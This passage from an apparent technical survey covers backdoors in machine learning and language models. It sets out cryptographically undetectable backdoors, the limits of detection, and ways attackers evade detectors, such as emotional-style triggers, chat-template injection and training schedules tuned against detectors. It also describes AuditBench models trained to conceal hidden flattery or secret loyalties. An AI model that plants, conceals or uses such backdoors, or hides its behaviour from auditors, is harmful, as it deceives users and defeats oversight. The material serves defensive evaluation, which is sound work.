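This limit applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank checks the classifier on a random sample of applications and finds it accurate. The supplier then sells customers a tiny change to their application that guarantees approval, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

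The paper's simplest backdoor shows that a model can have a tiny failure rate on random inputs and still be open to attack on every input. The attacker divides an input's numbers into k groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. The backdoor responds only if the count of non-negative numbers in every group is odd or even as chosen. With 64 groups, a random input has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching, or about 5 × 10⁻²⁰. A tester would need more than 5 × 10¹⁹ random inputs to bring the 3/n limit down to that failure rate. Yet the attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number per group.

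### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Someone who reads the network's design could notice that odd-or-even check. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore asked whether an attacker can hide a backdoor from any practical test. They compare an honest training procedure, which produces a model h, with the attacker's procedure, which produces a model g and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change an input so that g changes its answer. A tester A receives one of the two models and outputs 1 to report a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient tester,

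| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(g) = 1] | is negligible.

Cryptographers call two groups of models computationally indistinguishable if every efficient tester flags them at rates that differ by a negligible amount. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the security parameter, such as the length of the key. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. When backdoored models are indistinguishable from honestly trained ones in this sense, an efficient detector that flags 5% of the honest models will also flag almost exactly 5% of the backdoored ones, so a flag gives no useful evidence of a backdoor.

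The first construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model that reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer specified in the message. Otherwise it answers as the original model would. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements this for image classifiers by hiding the message and signature in the lowest-order bits of certain pixels.

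A tester with only black-box access would have to forge a digital signature to see any difference between the backdoored model and the original. This holds for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography assumes that they exist.

A tester with white-box access might notice the signature checker by examining the weights, but still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor. Seeing triggered inputs wouldn't help the tester make new ones. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size and with one extra layer, so that gradient descent leaves it unchanged.

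The second construction also hides the backdoor from testers who have the weights and the training data. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is stronger because such testers can do more than black-box testers can. But the construction covers far fewer models. Its main version applies to networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, drawing them from a distribution with a secret direction. Adding a secret pattern to an input then reverses the sign of every hidden feature, which reverses the answer.

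A tester would have to solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers to tell these weights from honestly trained ones. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for another type of network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption. Unlike the signature version, both constructions use the same secret pattern on every input, which is a weakness because anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy the pattern.

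These results also limit what anyone can certify about adversarial examples. Suppose a training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, and an efficient program examines classifiers and approves the robust ones. If an attacker has an undetectable backdoor for that training method, the program will approve the backdoored classifiers almost as often, even though the attacker can turn any input into an adversarial example. The signature construction creates this problem for any training method if the program can only query the classifier. If the program can read the weights, the 2022 paper proves this only for its two types of network.

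*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports that Kalavasis and colleagues later extended the white-box result to arbitrary neural networks and language models by using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique, which is still impractical, scrambles programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. That paper and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) both study how to hide backdoors in pre-trained image classifiers. The second paper also notes that an earlier backdoor for language models is not fully undetectable in the white-box setting, although no efficient search can find its trigger even with the weights.

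Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for certain deep networks, the honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution, so even a tester with unlimited computing power can do little better than guess which is which. The result requires whole-number inputs, a fixed random first layer that compresses them, and later layers that neither shrink nor stretch differences too much. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that the network treats as nearly identical, whereas most backdoors make a small change to the input produce a wrong answer.

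Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, with the lattice-based backdoor from 2022, someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. That backdoor is undetectable, but it gives its owner no advantage over an ordinary attacker. They prove that the key in the new construction does give an advantage, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

### Why a detector needs assumptions about the attacker

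A detector can't work against every backdoor, even when the attacker doesn't use cryptography. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, consider an attacker who replaces some of the training examples before an ordinary training run. The detector gets the trained model and some clean examples, and has to decide whether the attacker replaced any training examples.

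To prove that this is impossible in general, they made the task easier. Their detector sees the whole training set and knows the exact distribution of clean examples. It also has to deal only with poisoned examples whose distribution differs greatly from the clean one. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same example, and require it to be at least 1 − β. If there are infinitely many possible examples, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and backdoor against which it does no better than guessing. If there are |X| possible examples, a detector with an error rate of at most α needs a training set of at least about

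N ≈ √( β · |X| · ln(1/(2α)) )

A hypothetical example shows where the square root comes from. Clean records are spread evenly over a trillion possibilities. The attacker replaces the whole training set with records from a secret selection of one billion of them, so β is 0.001 and the distributions barely overlap. A training set of 1,000 records almost certainly contains no repeats, and each record looks like an ordinary random one. A detector that doesn't know the secret selection has no evidence of the attack until records start to repeat. For an error rate of 10%, the formula gives about 40,000 records.

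Pichler and colleagues calculated the limit for common datasets, with an error rate of 10% and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flower measurements | 10⁶ | 10 |
| Heart disease records | 10¹³ | 10⁵ |
| Census records | 10²¹ | 10⁹ |
| Handwritten digits | 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10⁹⁴² |
| Small colour photographs | 10⁷³⁹⁸ | 10³⁶⁹⁷ |

They also proved that detection is possible when there are few enough possible examples. With ten possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned and the same β, about 26,500 training examples are enough to guarantee an error rate below 10%.

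The enormous numbers for pictures include every possible arrangement of pixels, and nearly all of these look like noise. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a detector designed on the assumption that clean pictures look like photographs or that triggers are small. Pichler and colleagues agree that detectors can work in specific scenarios, and they conclude that a detector needs assumptions about the data or the attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues made a similar argument about telling planted features from natural ones.

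An attacker who knows these assumptions can exploit them. Pichler and colleagues built a simple detector that measures all examples along one direction and checks whether the results match clean data. They then moved the poisoned examples so that these measurements kept the same distribution. Poisoning about half of the 150 examples moved the classifier's decision boundary, but the detector's statistical test gave a p-value of 0.24, well above the level that would raise an alarm.

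### When a defender can recognise the trigger

A defender has an easier task if the suspicious input is already at hand. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class of functions.
2. Chance picks a trigger from that distribution.
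3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c · VC · ε or one half, whichever is larger. Here c stays within fixed limits, and VC is the class's VC dimension, which measures how flexible its functions are. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible combination.

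To win, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspect function, learns a new function from the sample, and compares the two functions' answers on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. This works because a small enough sample probably contains none of the inputs that the attacker changed. If ε = 10⁻⁶ and the VC dimension is 1,000, a sample of 200,000 inputs has at most a 20% chance of including a changed input, and the learned function is wrong on at most 0.5% of inputs on average. With enough votes, the defender's chance of losing is provably at most about 1.5%.

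For large neural networks, this guarantee is weak because the VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. The general method also takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions. But if one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for the class of all reasonably small logic circuits. The attacker can scramble the circuit so well that the defender can't recognise the trigger even when shown it.

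Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no checks to an input and returns the answer at the end of the branch. If inputs are uniformly random strings of bits, only about one in a billion reaches the end of a branch with 30 checks. The defender can reject inputs that follow very long branches, which takes no more time than running the tree once.

The attacker has no control over the trigger in step 2. Christiano and colleagues need this rule because an attacker who chose the trigger could hide the backdoor too easily. Real attackers choose their triggers, so the favourable results don't directly apply to them. The result about circuits still applies, because choosing the trigger only helps the attacker.

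### What the attacker needs

The undetectable constructions require control over the model's design, its weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to someone else's training data is much weaker. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't plant a trigger rule that is easy to install but impossible to reconstruct. If a model can learn the rule from labelled examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and get a working copy. The attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

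Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easier rule, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together, while with the harder rule both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the poisoned examples come from the same distribution as the inputs used to judge the attack, and that the defender has correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs, which are often the hardest thing to get. The theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule of a known backdoor, so it doesn't help a tester who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists.

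A customer can also make tampering during training harder by supplying the random numbers and requiring a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. This approach also helps much less if the customer relies on the supplier to decide how to train the model.

The backdoors that detectors have caught, such as fixed patches and memorised phrases, are simpler than these constructions. A defender who holds the original weights can also compare them with those of the model being tested. The theorems show that a clean result can't rule out a sophisticated attack, but looking for simpler ones can still be worthwhile.

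### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains how a defender can remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, and compares this to washing your hands without first checking for germs. The defender runs the model on random inputs and uses its responses to work out the answer for the input that matters, without running the model directly on that input.

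Their introductory example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions. Suppose n is 100 and the user wants 30 + 50. The user picks a random number, say 17, and asks for 30 + 17 and 50 − 17. The program answers 47 and 33, so the user asks for 47 + 33 and gets 80. This can work even if the program always gets 30 + 50 wrong, because the user never asks that question. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely.

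A similar method works for a model whose correct answers follow an almost linear function. For an input x, the defender picks two random points on a line through x, runs the model on both, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the correct answer at x. If the answers are 14 at distance 4 and 18 at distance 8, the answer at x should be 10, regardless of the model's own output there. The defender repeats this and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers have little effect. The points must be sampled carefully so that each one, on its own, looks like an ordinary random input. The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input features. However, small errors in the model's answers can grow in proportion to the number of features.

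Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Each method's result is essentially the same whether or not the model had a backdoor. The defender has to assume that the true relationship between inputs and labels has the required form. The model must also be accurate on average, which a random test can check. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs or writing text has such a form. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work on real models.

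Most practical repairs don't come with this kind of proof. For example, the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) removes backdoors from language models, but only after someone has identified the trigger and how the attacker inserts it. In the final TrojAI report, Reese and colleagues conclude that defenders can't be certain a repaired model is completely clean.

### Guarantees for named kinds of trigger

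A certified defence guarantees that triggers of a stated kind can't change a model's answer by more than a stated amount. One such defence is randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise to an input many times and averages the model's answers. In the version that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed in 2022, a change to the input has almost no effect on the average if it is much smaller than the noise level the defender chose. This holds for any model, even one from a malicious supplier. However, the averaged answers stay accurate only if the true answers vary smoothly from one input to the next.

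An attacker who knows σ can use a larger trigger, and raising σ makes the model less accurate. The 2024 paper also objects that a malicious supplier can corrupt the answers for a whole neighbourhood around one chosen input, such as a particular person's tax return, and the average will then be wrong too. The two papers are consistent, because smoothing guarantees that similar inputs get similar answers, not that those answers are right. Pichler and colleagues note that existing smoothing certificates against backdoors cover only very small, faint triggers.

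If a class of triggers is small enough, a tester can try them all. A digit image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey allows 200,704 single-pixel triggers. Trying each on 100 pictures takes about 20 million runs and shows whether any of them works on those pictures. Even with patches of 3 by 3 pixels, there are far too many to try, so the tester has to rely on a search that may miss some.

### What a negative report can say

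Testers who find no backdoor should report which triggers and payloads they looked for, what access they had, and how often the same search finds backdoors known to be present. For an image classifier, they might report that they had the weights and 500 clean pictures, and searched for fixed patches of up to 6 by 6 pixels that send at least 90% of pictures to one label. They might add that they planted 60 such backdoors in other models of the same design, and that the search found all 60 but none in the model under test. They should also list what they did not look for, such as larger patches, patterns over the whole picture and triggers that work on only one class.

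By the 3/n rule, if the 60 planted backdoors were a random sample of their kind, finding all of them means, with 95% confidence, that the search misses fewer than about 5% of such backdoors. That figure does not apply if an attacker knows how the search works and designs a backdoor to avoid it. If the testers could only query the model, they should state this prominently in the report, because a signature-based backdoor would pass any test they could feasibly run.

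## What would a test suite for trojans have to cover?

"Test suite" can mean either a set of inputs or a collection of models. A tester with one suspect model needs inputs that would set off many kinds of backdoor. A researcher with a new detector needs a collection of models, some clean and some backdoored, to measure how often the detector is right. The tester also depends on such a collection, because inputs that set off nothing are reassuring only if they have exposed similar backdoors in other models.

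### Inputs for examining one model

Many triggers work only in the right position or on the right class, so the test suite has to try each trigger in different positions and on different classes. For a traffic-sign classifier with 43 classes, testing 50 patches in 9 positions on 10 pictures of each class takes 193,500 runs, which is practical if the classifier is small. The tester should then count the results for each class separately. If one patch makes the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs but doesn't affect the other classes, only about 5% of all the pictures with that patch get the label "speed limit", so the label change rate over all classes would look harmless.

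The test suite would also have to compare each result with a clean model's. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for language models, measured how often triggers made chat models comply with harmful requests. A one-word trigger succeeded 89.8% of the time on a backdoored Mistral-7B and 90.9% of the time on a backdoored Llama-2-13B. But the original Mistral already complied with 83.2% of the requests containing the trigger, while the original Llama complied with 15.8%. A success rate of about 90% is therefore strong evidence of a backdoor in Llama but weak evidence of one in Mistral.

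Testers also have to look for more than wrong answers. TrojAI's advertising model answered the question correctly before it promoted a product, so a test that checked only the answer would have passed the model. An attacker who knows a fixed list of test inputs can choose a trigger that isn't on it, so testers should generate new inputs from each family of triggers for every test.

### Models for examining a detector

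A collection of models needs reliable records of which ones are backdoored, and the clean models should match the backdoored ones in everything except the backdoor. If the backdoored models had all been trained for longer than the clean ones, a detector could score well by detecting longer training. Part of the collection must also stay secret, or developers will adjust their detectors to it.

The US programme TrojAI has the fullest published design. Reese and colleagues report that its organisers built 19,264 models, ranging from tiny malware classifiers to language models with 9 billion parameters, and put trojans in about half of them. They usually divided each round's models into a training set, which they published, and test and holdout sets, which they withheld.

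Teams submitted their detectors as containers, files that bundle a program with everything it needs to run. NIST ran each container on the withheld models, without internet access, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The test models were withheld, so teams couldn't examine them by hand. But teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and might have improved their scores by trial and error, so the organisers used the holdout set to check for this. In later rounds the organisers published fewer training models, sometimes only one clean and one backdoored, because someone checking an unfamiliar model may have little to compare it with.

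The organisers varied the triggers and payloads widely:

- **Images.** Triggers included coloured and textured patches and filters over the whole picture, with up to four triggers in one model. The organisers also put triggers on pictures of unaffected classes and kept the correct labels, so that the model had to learn the combination of class and trigger. In object detection, triggers could make a model delete, add, move or relabel the box around an object.
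- **Text.** Triggers were words or short phrases. The organisers did not try triggers that change the style of a whole text.
- **Reinforcement learning.** Agents learned to cross a grid to a goal without stepping in lava. In one version, the trigger was a cross of five lava squares, which could occur by chance, so an attacker would not need to tamper with the agent's sensors. In a three-dimensional version, the trigger was a pattern of movement, such as other objects tailing the agent.
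- **Malware classifiers.** A trigger had to leave the file usable. For PDF files, the classifier read 135 numbers, such as the page count. The organisers altered the most influential numbers and kept only changes that they could turn back into a valid PDF.

One text round was easier than the organisers intended. Its triggers included the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and the backdoored model completed the phrase whenever it read "mercury", so anyone who sampled the model's continuations could find the trigger. In a later round, the organisers still used fixed phrases as triggers, but trained the models to change the meaning of their answers instead of reciting a fixed response.

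How the organisers trained the models also affected how hard the trojans were to detect. They preferred to train each model from scratch, starting from different random weights. Models fine-tuned from the same source keep weights close to the original, which makes unusual changes easier to find by comparing weights. But all the language-model rounds used fine-tuning, because training from scratch would have taken too much computing power, so their results may overstate how well weight analysis works.

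The final report also discusses attackers who edit weights directly. One method, BadEdit, needs only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. Other researchers have used such edits to make a topic, such as computer science, the trigger. The organisers left out changes to a model's architecture, since a buyer can compare the delivered design with the published one. A more general collection should include such changes, because not every user makes that comparison and STRIP, the input-blending method, has missed an architectural backdoor.

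### Scoring the detectors

TrojAI first scored detectors by cross-entropy. A detector gives each model a probability p of being backdoored, and its loss is

−ln(p) if the model is backdoored, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean.

Always answering 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 per model. Suppose a detector gives the right answer with 95% confidence for 99 models and wrongly calls one clean model backdoored with 99.9% confidence. The 99 right answers add up to a loss of about 5.1, and the single mistake adds 6.9. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' probabilities in this way. The organisers later made the AUC their main measure because it depends only on how the detector ranks the models.

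A test suite should report the share of backdoored models caught at one or more low false-positive rates as well as the AUC, because a detector can have a high AUC and still catch nothing at those rates. For example, if 5% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model and the other 95% score lower than every backdoored model, the AUC is 0.95. But a user who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of clean models would have to set the threshold above every backdoored model's score, so the detector would catch none of them.

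A test suite also needs a separate score for what a detector reveals about the backdoor. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2022 edition of the competition, in which some entrants had to find the target label and others the position and shape of a patch. The organisers scored patch predictions by dividing the area shared by the predicted and real patches by the area that at least one of them covered. The best entry for target labels was right 98.6% of the time, while the best patch predictions scored only 28.4%.

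For repaired models, TrojAI used a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (share of attack success removed) × (accuracy after repair / accuracy before repair)

If a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For language models, the organisers replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. The best entry on the leaderboard in the final report had a fidelity of 0.52.

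### What went wrong outside the usual test

TrojAI's evaluators looked for two kinds of overfitting. They compared scores on the training, test and holdout sets, and ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two.

Many detectors did better on the training models than on the withheld ones. Three consecutive submissions from one team did very well in training but poorly on both withheld sets, the test set and the holdout set. The team's next version did worse in training but better on the withheld models. Scores on the test set were not much better than on the holdout set, so there was no sign that teams had fitted their detectors to the test set through repeated submissions.

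Comparing detectors across rounds exposed a different problem. A single leaderboard score could not have shown whether a detector had become more general or more specialised. One team's detector did well on round 4 but poorly on rounds 2 and 3, although all three rounds used image classifiers. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round.

Reese and colleagues found that many detectors worked on new model designs and datasets but were extremely sensitive to other settings, including the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data and the type of trigger. Combining detectors from different teams worked better on the test set than combining several from one team, but results on the holdout set varied.

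The evaluators also tested triggers that only sometimes work. TrojAI normally excluded models with such triggers, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may not need a reliable one. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 89%.

In a question-answering round, the usual backdoored models had to score above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the attacker's answer. Most of the models with weaker backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors did almost as well on these, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. In a language-model round, four detectors had a perfect AUC on models whose triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst were about as good as guessing.

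That was the language-model round in which models completed their own triggers. A weakly planted trigger is probably less well memorised, which may explain why some detectors lost their advantage. The samples were also small, with 12 models in the ordinary test set and only 12 selected by the evaluators for the comparison with weaker triggers.

### How strongly the attacker plants the backdoor

Attack success is only one measure of how strongly a model has learned a backdoor. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, varied the training itself. They planted backdoors in a text classifier called RoBERTa, using three kinds of trigger: a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure. They then compared three training schedules:

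| Schedule | Share of data poisoned | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | When attack success reached 70% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | When attack success reached 70% |
| Aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | After 200 passes through the data |

The researchers tested two trigger inversion methods, PICCOLO and DBS, and a "meta classifier" that learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. On an existing TrojAI round, the three methods detected between 69% and 81% of backdoored models. Both the conservative and the aggressive schedule made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. On a hate speech dataset, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

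The two schedules defeat trigger inversion in different ways. After conservative training, the search can still follow the gradient towards the trigger. But the loss there remains high, about 5.0 in one example against 0.6 after moderate training, so the detector may not identify it as a trigger. After aggressive training, the model responds to the exact trigger but not to similar text, so the gradient gives almost no guidance until the search is already very close. Aggressive training also changes the weights so much that they no longer resemble the meta classifier's training examples.

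An attacker needs no special knowledge to change training settings such as the learning rate and the share of data poisoned. TrojAI's language models were trained only with learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00004 and with 1% to 10% of the data poisoned. The organisers had 197 trigger phrases, but varying the phrases doesn't make up for a narrow range of training settings.

The experiments used only one model design. The researchers suggest training detectors on backdoors planted at different strengths as a partial remedy. A test suite should still keep some settings secret to measure how the detector handles an unfamiliar attack.

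### Triggers without fixed words, and what later training does to them

In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor triggered by the emotional style of a request. They used a language model to rewrite ordinary instructions in four styles, such as hostile or humble, while keeping the meaning. For the main instruction-following dataset, they needed only 364 rewritten examples, or 1% of the training data. The trigger worked at least 98.25% of the time across all the main tests on four language models with about 7 billion parameters each.

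Capital letters, repeated punctuation and emoji did not fully explain the effect. Adding all three to neutral requests activated the backdoor 45.3% of the time on average. Emotional requests still activated it 93.1% of the time after all three were removed. When the researchers rewrote 200 emotional requests in a neutral tone, none activated the backdoor.

ONION, a filter that removes unlikely words, reduced a two-word trigger's success from 96.7% to 25.8% on a news classification task, but the emotional trigger still worked every time. On another task, a method that looks for clusters of unusual training examples found none of the poisoned ones. CleanGen, which compares the suspect model's word choices with those of a clean reference model, offered some protection, but the defender needs a suitable clean model.

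A collection of only fixed phrases would not expose this weakness in the filters. But someone testing a single model may find an emotional trigger easier to set off than a secret phrase, because a set of ordinary requests that includes some from angry and very polite users could activate it by chance.

The same study shows why a suite should include further training after the attack. Liu and colleagues trained backdoored models for four more passes on clean instructions, and the table gives attack success before and after.

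| Trigger | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional style | 99.6% → 94.1% | 99.3% → 90.4% |
| Fixed sentence structure | 99.1% → 0.6% | 99.2% → 85.0% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 99.2% → 80.9% | 98.6% → 75.1% |
| "Discussing OpenAI" | 99.1% → 61.4% | 98.8% → 59.6% |

A test suite has to measure the effect of further training for each combination of trigger, model and task. In one test on Llama 2, clean training appeared to remove the backdoor with the sentence-structure trigger. The same trigger mostly survived on Vicuna, and it also survived in a news classifier built on Llama 2, where it still worked 99.7% of the time after clean training.

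### Targets, routes, payloads and model size

A test suite needs single-target, class-conditional and all-to-all backdoors. In tests by Mirzaei and colleagues, Neural Cleanse did much worse on all-to-all backdoors than on single-target ones. The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge used only single-target backdoors, so a detector could get a perfect score there and still do badly on all-to-all ones.

How a model acquires a behaviour can matter as much as the behaviour itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, into language models. They taught some models with example conversations and others with documents that described the behaviour. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit the behaviour, which made 56 models in all.

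An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write varied openings for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The tool's success rate was above 80% for models taught with documents, but its advantage over chat alone largely disappeared for models taught with conversations and given the stronger concealment training. Researchers who had tested the tool only on document-trained models would have greatly overestimated its effectiveness.

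Some trojans leave the model's weights unchanged. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack on the chat template, a file supplied with a model that arranges the conversation into the text the model reads. An attacker can make the template add a malicious instruction whenever the user's request contains a certain phrase. A scan of the weights cannot find this backdoor, so a suite for downloaded models also has to test the files that come with them.

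The payload affects how well a trigger works, and so how easy it is to find. In tests by Li and colleagues, the trigger "current year: 2024" made Llama-2-13B refuse requests 93.3% of the time. When the payload was to express a certain opinion on a topic, the same kind of trigger succeeded only 13.2% of the time. A detector tested only on refusals might miss the weaker effect.

A test suite also needs separate tests for models of different sizes, because weight analysis works much less well on large models. Reese and colleagues found that a large network doing a simple task offers more room to hide a backdoor, because many of its weights contribute little to ordinary answers. The suite should therefore include large models trained for easy tasks as well as models that need most of their capacity for their task.

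### Letting attackers respond

The 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge also tested adaptive attackers. In one track, entrants trained 200 backdoored digit classifiers to be hard for three known detectors to distinguish from clean ones. Each trigger still had to work more than 97% of the time.

The best of the three detectors had an AUC of 0.941 against ordinary backdoors. The winning entry reduced this to 0.493, slightly worse than guessing. The organisers then used another leading team's method to make trojaned models for a final round and invited people to detect them. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.603, but two new entries reached 1.00.

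Mazeika and colleagues conclude that stronger detectors may still find backdoors that evade existing ones. The final round supports this for small digit classifiers and one method of hiding a backdoor, but the attackers had no chance to respond to the winning detectors. A suite that measures security against adaptive attackers needs repeated rounds in which each side can study the other's latest method.

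### Clean models with trigger-like weaknesses

The collection should include clean models with natural trojans as controls. Without them, a detector that only detects strong shortcuts to one label may appear to detect tampering.

In TrojAI, mistakes by clean models were a major source of false alarms. The organisers tried to make their models accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, so that planted triggers would stand out. This made the comparison fairer, but it also made the collection less like the models people download. The programme left 28,235 models out of the official sets because they were surplus or not accurate enough. Some of the rejected clean models might have made useful difficult controls.

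Suppose a detector flags 1% of ordinary clean models and 60% of clean models with natural trojans. On a collection without natural trojans, its false-positive rate is 1%. If one clean model in ten has a natural trojan, the rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%

The suite should report these two groups separately, because flagging a natural trojan is a false positive for someone looking for sabotage but may be useful to a buyer.

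Controls should also differ in their training. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms on clean models sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training the models had received. If all the controls had the same amount, the suite could not measure that correlation.

### How many models are enough

A test suite needs enough models to show that a detector rarely misses backdoors, just as the 3/n rule requires enough test inputs. If a detector misses none of 59 randomly chosen backdoored models, its miss rate for backdoors of that kind is below 5% with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485. If it misses one, the researcher needs 93 models in total to support the same claim.

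Now suppose the suite covers four forms of trigger, three insertion routes, three target patterns and two payloads. That makes 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. Testing each one to this standard takes

72 × 59 = 4,248 backdoored models

before adding any clean ones. With three strengths of planting, the number rises to 12,744. Chance also matters more with so many tests. If the detector really missed 5% of models in every one of the 72 combinations, it would still have a perfect score in three or four of them on average.

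Making thousands of models is feasible for small classifiers, since TrojAI made more than 19,000 models, although its three language-model rounds had only 194 in total. Researchers can use fewer models by choosing combinations that include every pair of features at least once. In this example, that would take 12 combinations and 708 models, but it could miss a failure that occurs only when three features appear together.

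A user also needs to know how many alarms will be right. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a test with equal numbers of each, about 95% of its alarms are correct. Now someone runs it on a library of 10,000 models, ten of which are backdoored:

| Models | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 10 | 9 |
| Clean | 9,990 | about 500 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 509 |

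Only 9 of the 509 alarms, less than 2%, are correct. The detector for edited neurons has the same problem. A second detector with the same error rates could narrow the 509 flagged models to about 33, eight of them backdoored, if the two detectors made mistakes independently. Natural trojans make independent mistakes less likely, because the same weakness can mislead both detectors.

For such a library, the false-positive rate has to be far below 5%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.1%, a researcher would need to test 2,995 clean models and get no false alarms. Even at a rate of 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be false.

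### What current benchmarks leave out

The main benchmarks collect different things, so a high score on one can't stand in for a test on another.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Triggers or conditions | How the behaviour gets in | Payloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI, Reese and colleagues | Clean and backdoored models of many types | Patches, filters, phrases, surroundings, file features | Mainly poisoned data | Wrong labels, altered text, unsafe moves |
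| Trojan Detection Challenge 2022, Mazeika and colleagues | 8,000 image classifiers | Patches and whole-image patterns | Fine-tuning that imitates clean models | One chosen label |
| BackdoorLLM, Li and colleagues | Eight attacks and seven defences for language models | Words, topics, prompt templates, internal activations | Poisoned data, edited weights, altered activations, prompts | Refusals, harmful or biased text, wrong reasoning |
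| AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues | 56 language models with hidden behaviours | Often none, sometimes a particular context | Fine-tuning on documents or conversations | Flattery, secret loyalties and other behaviours |

*ELBA-Bench* (2025), another benchmark for language models, focuses on attacks that fine-tune only a small part of a model or none of it. Yan and colleagues count BackdoorBench (2022) among the benchmarks that use default training settings, so their criticism applies to it as well as to TrojAI. AuditBench credits its investigator for describing a behaviour known to be there, which doesn't measure how often the investigator would wrongly flag a clean model.

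The largest gaps concern agents. Reese and colleagues list speech, advanced reasoning models and agents built on language models among the areas that TrojAI did not cover. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, reports that there are still few defences designed specifically for agent backdoors.

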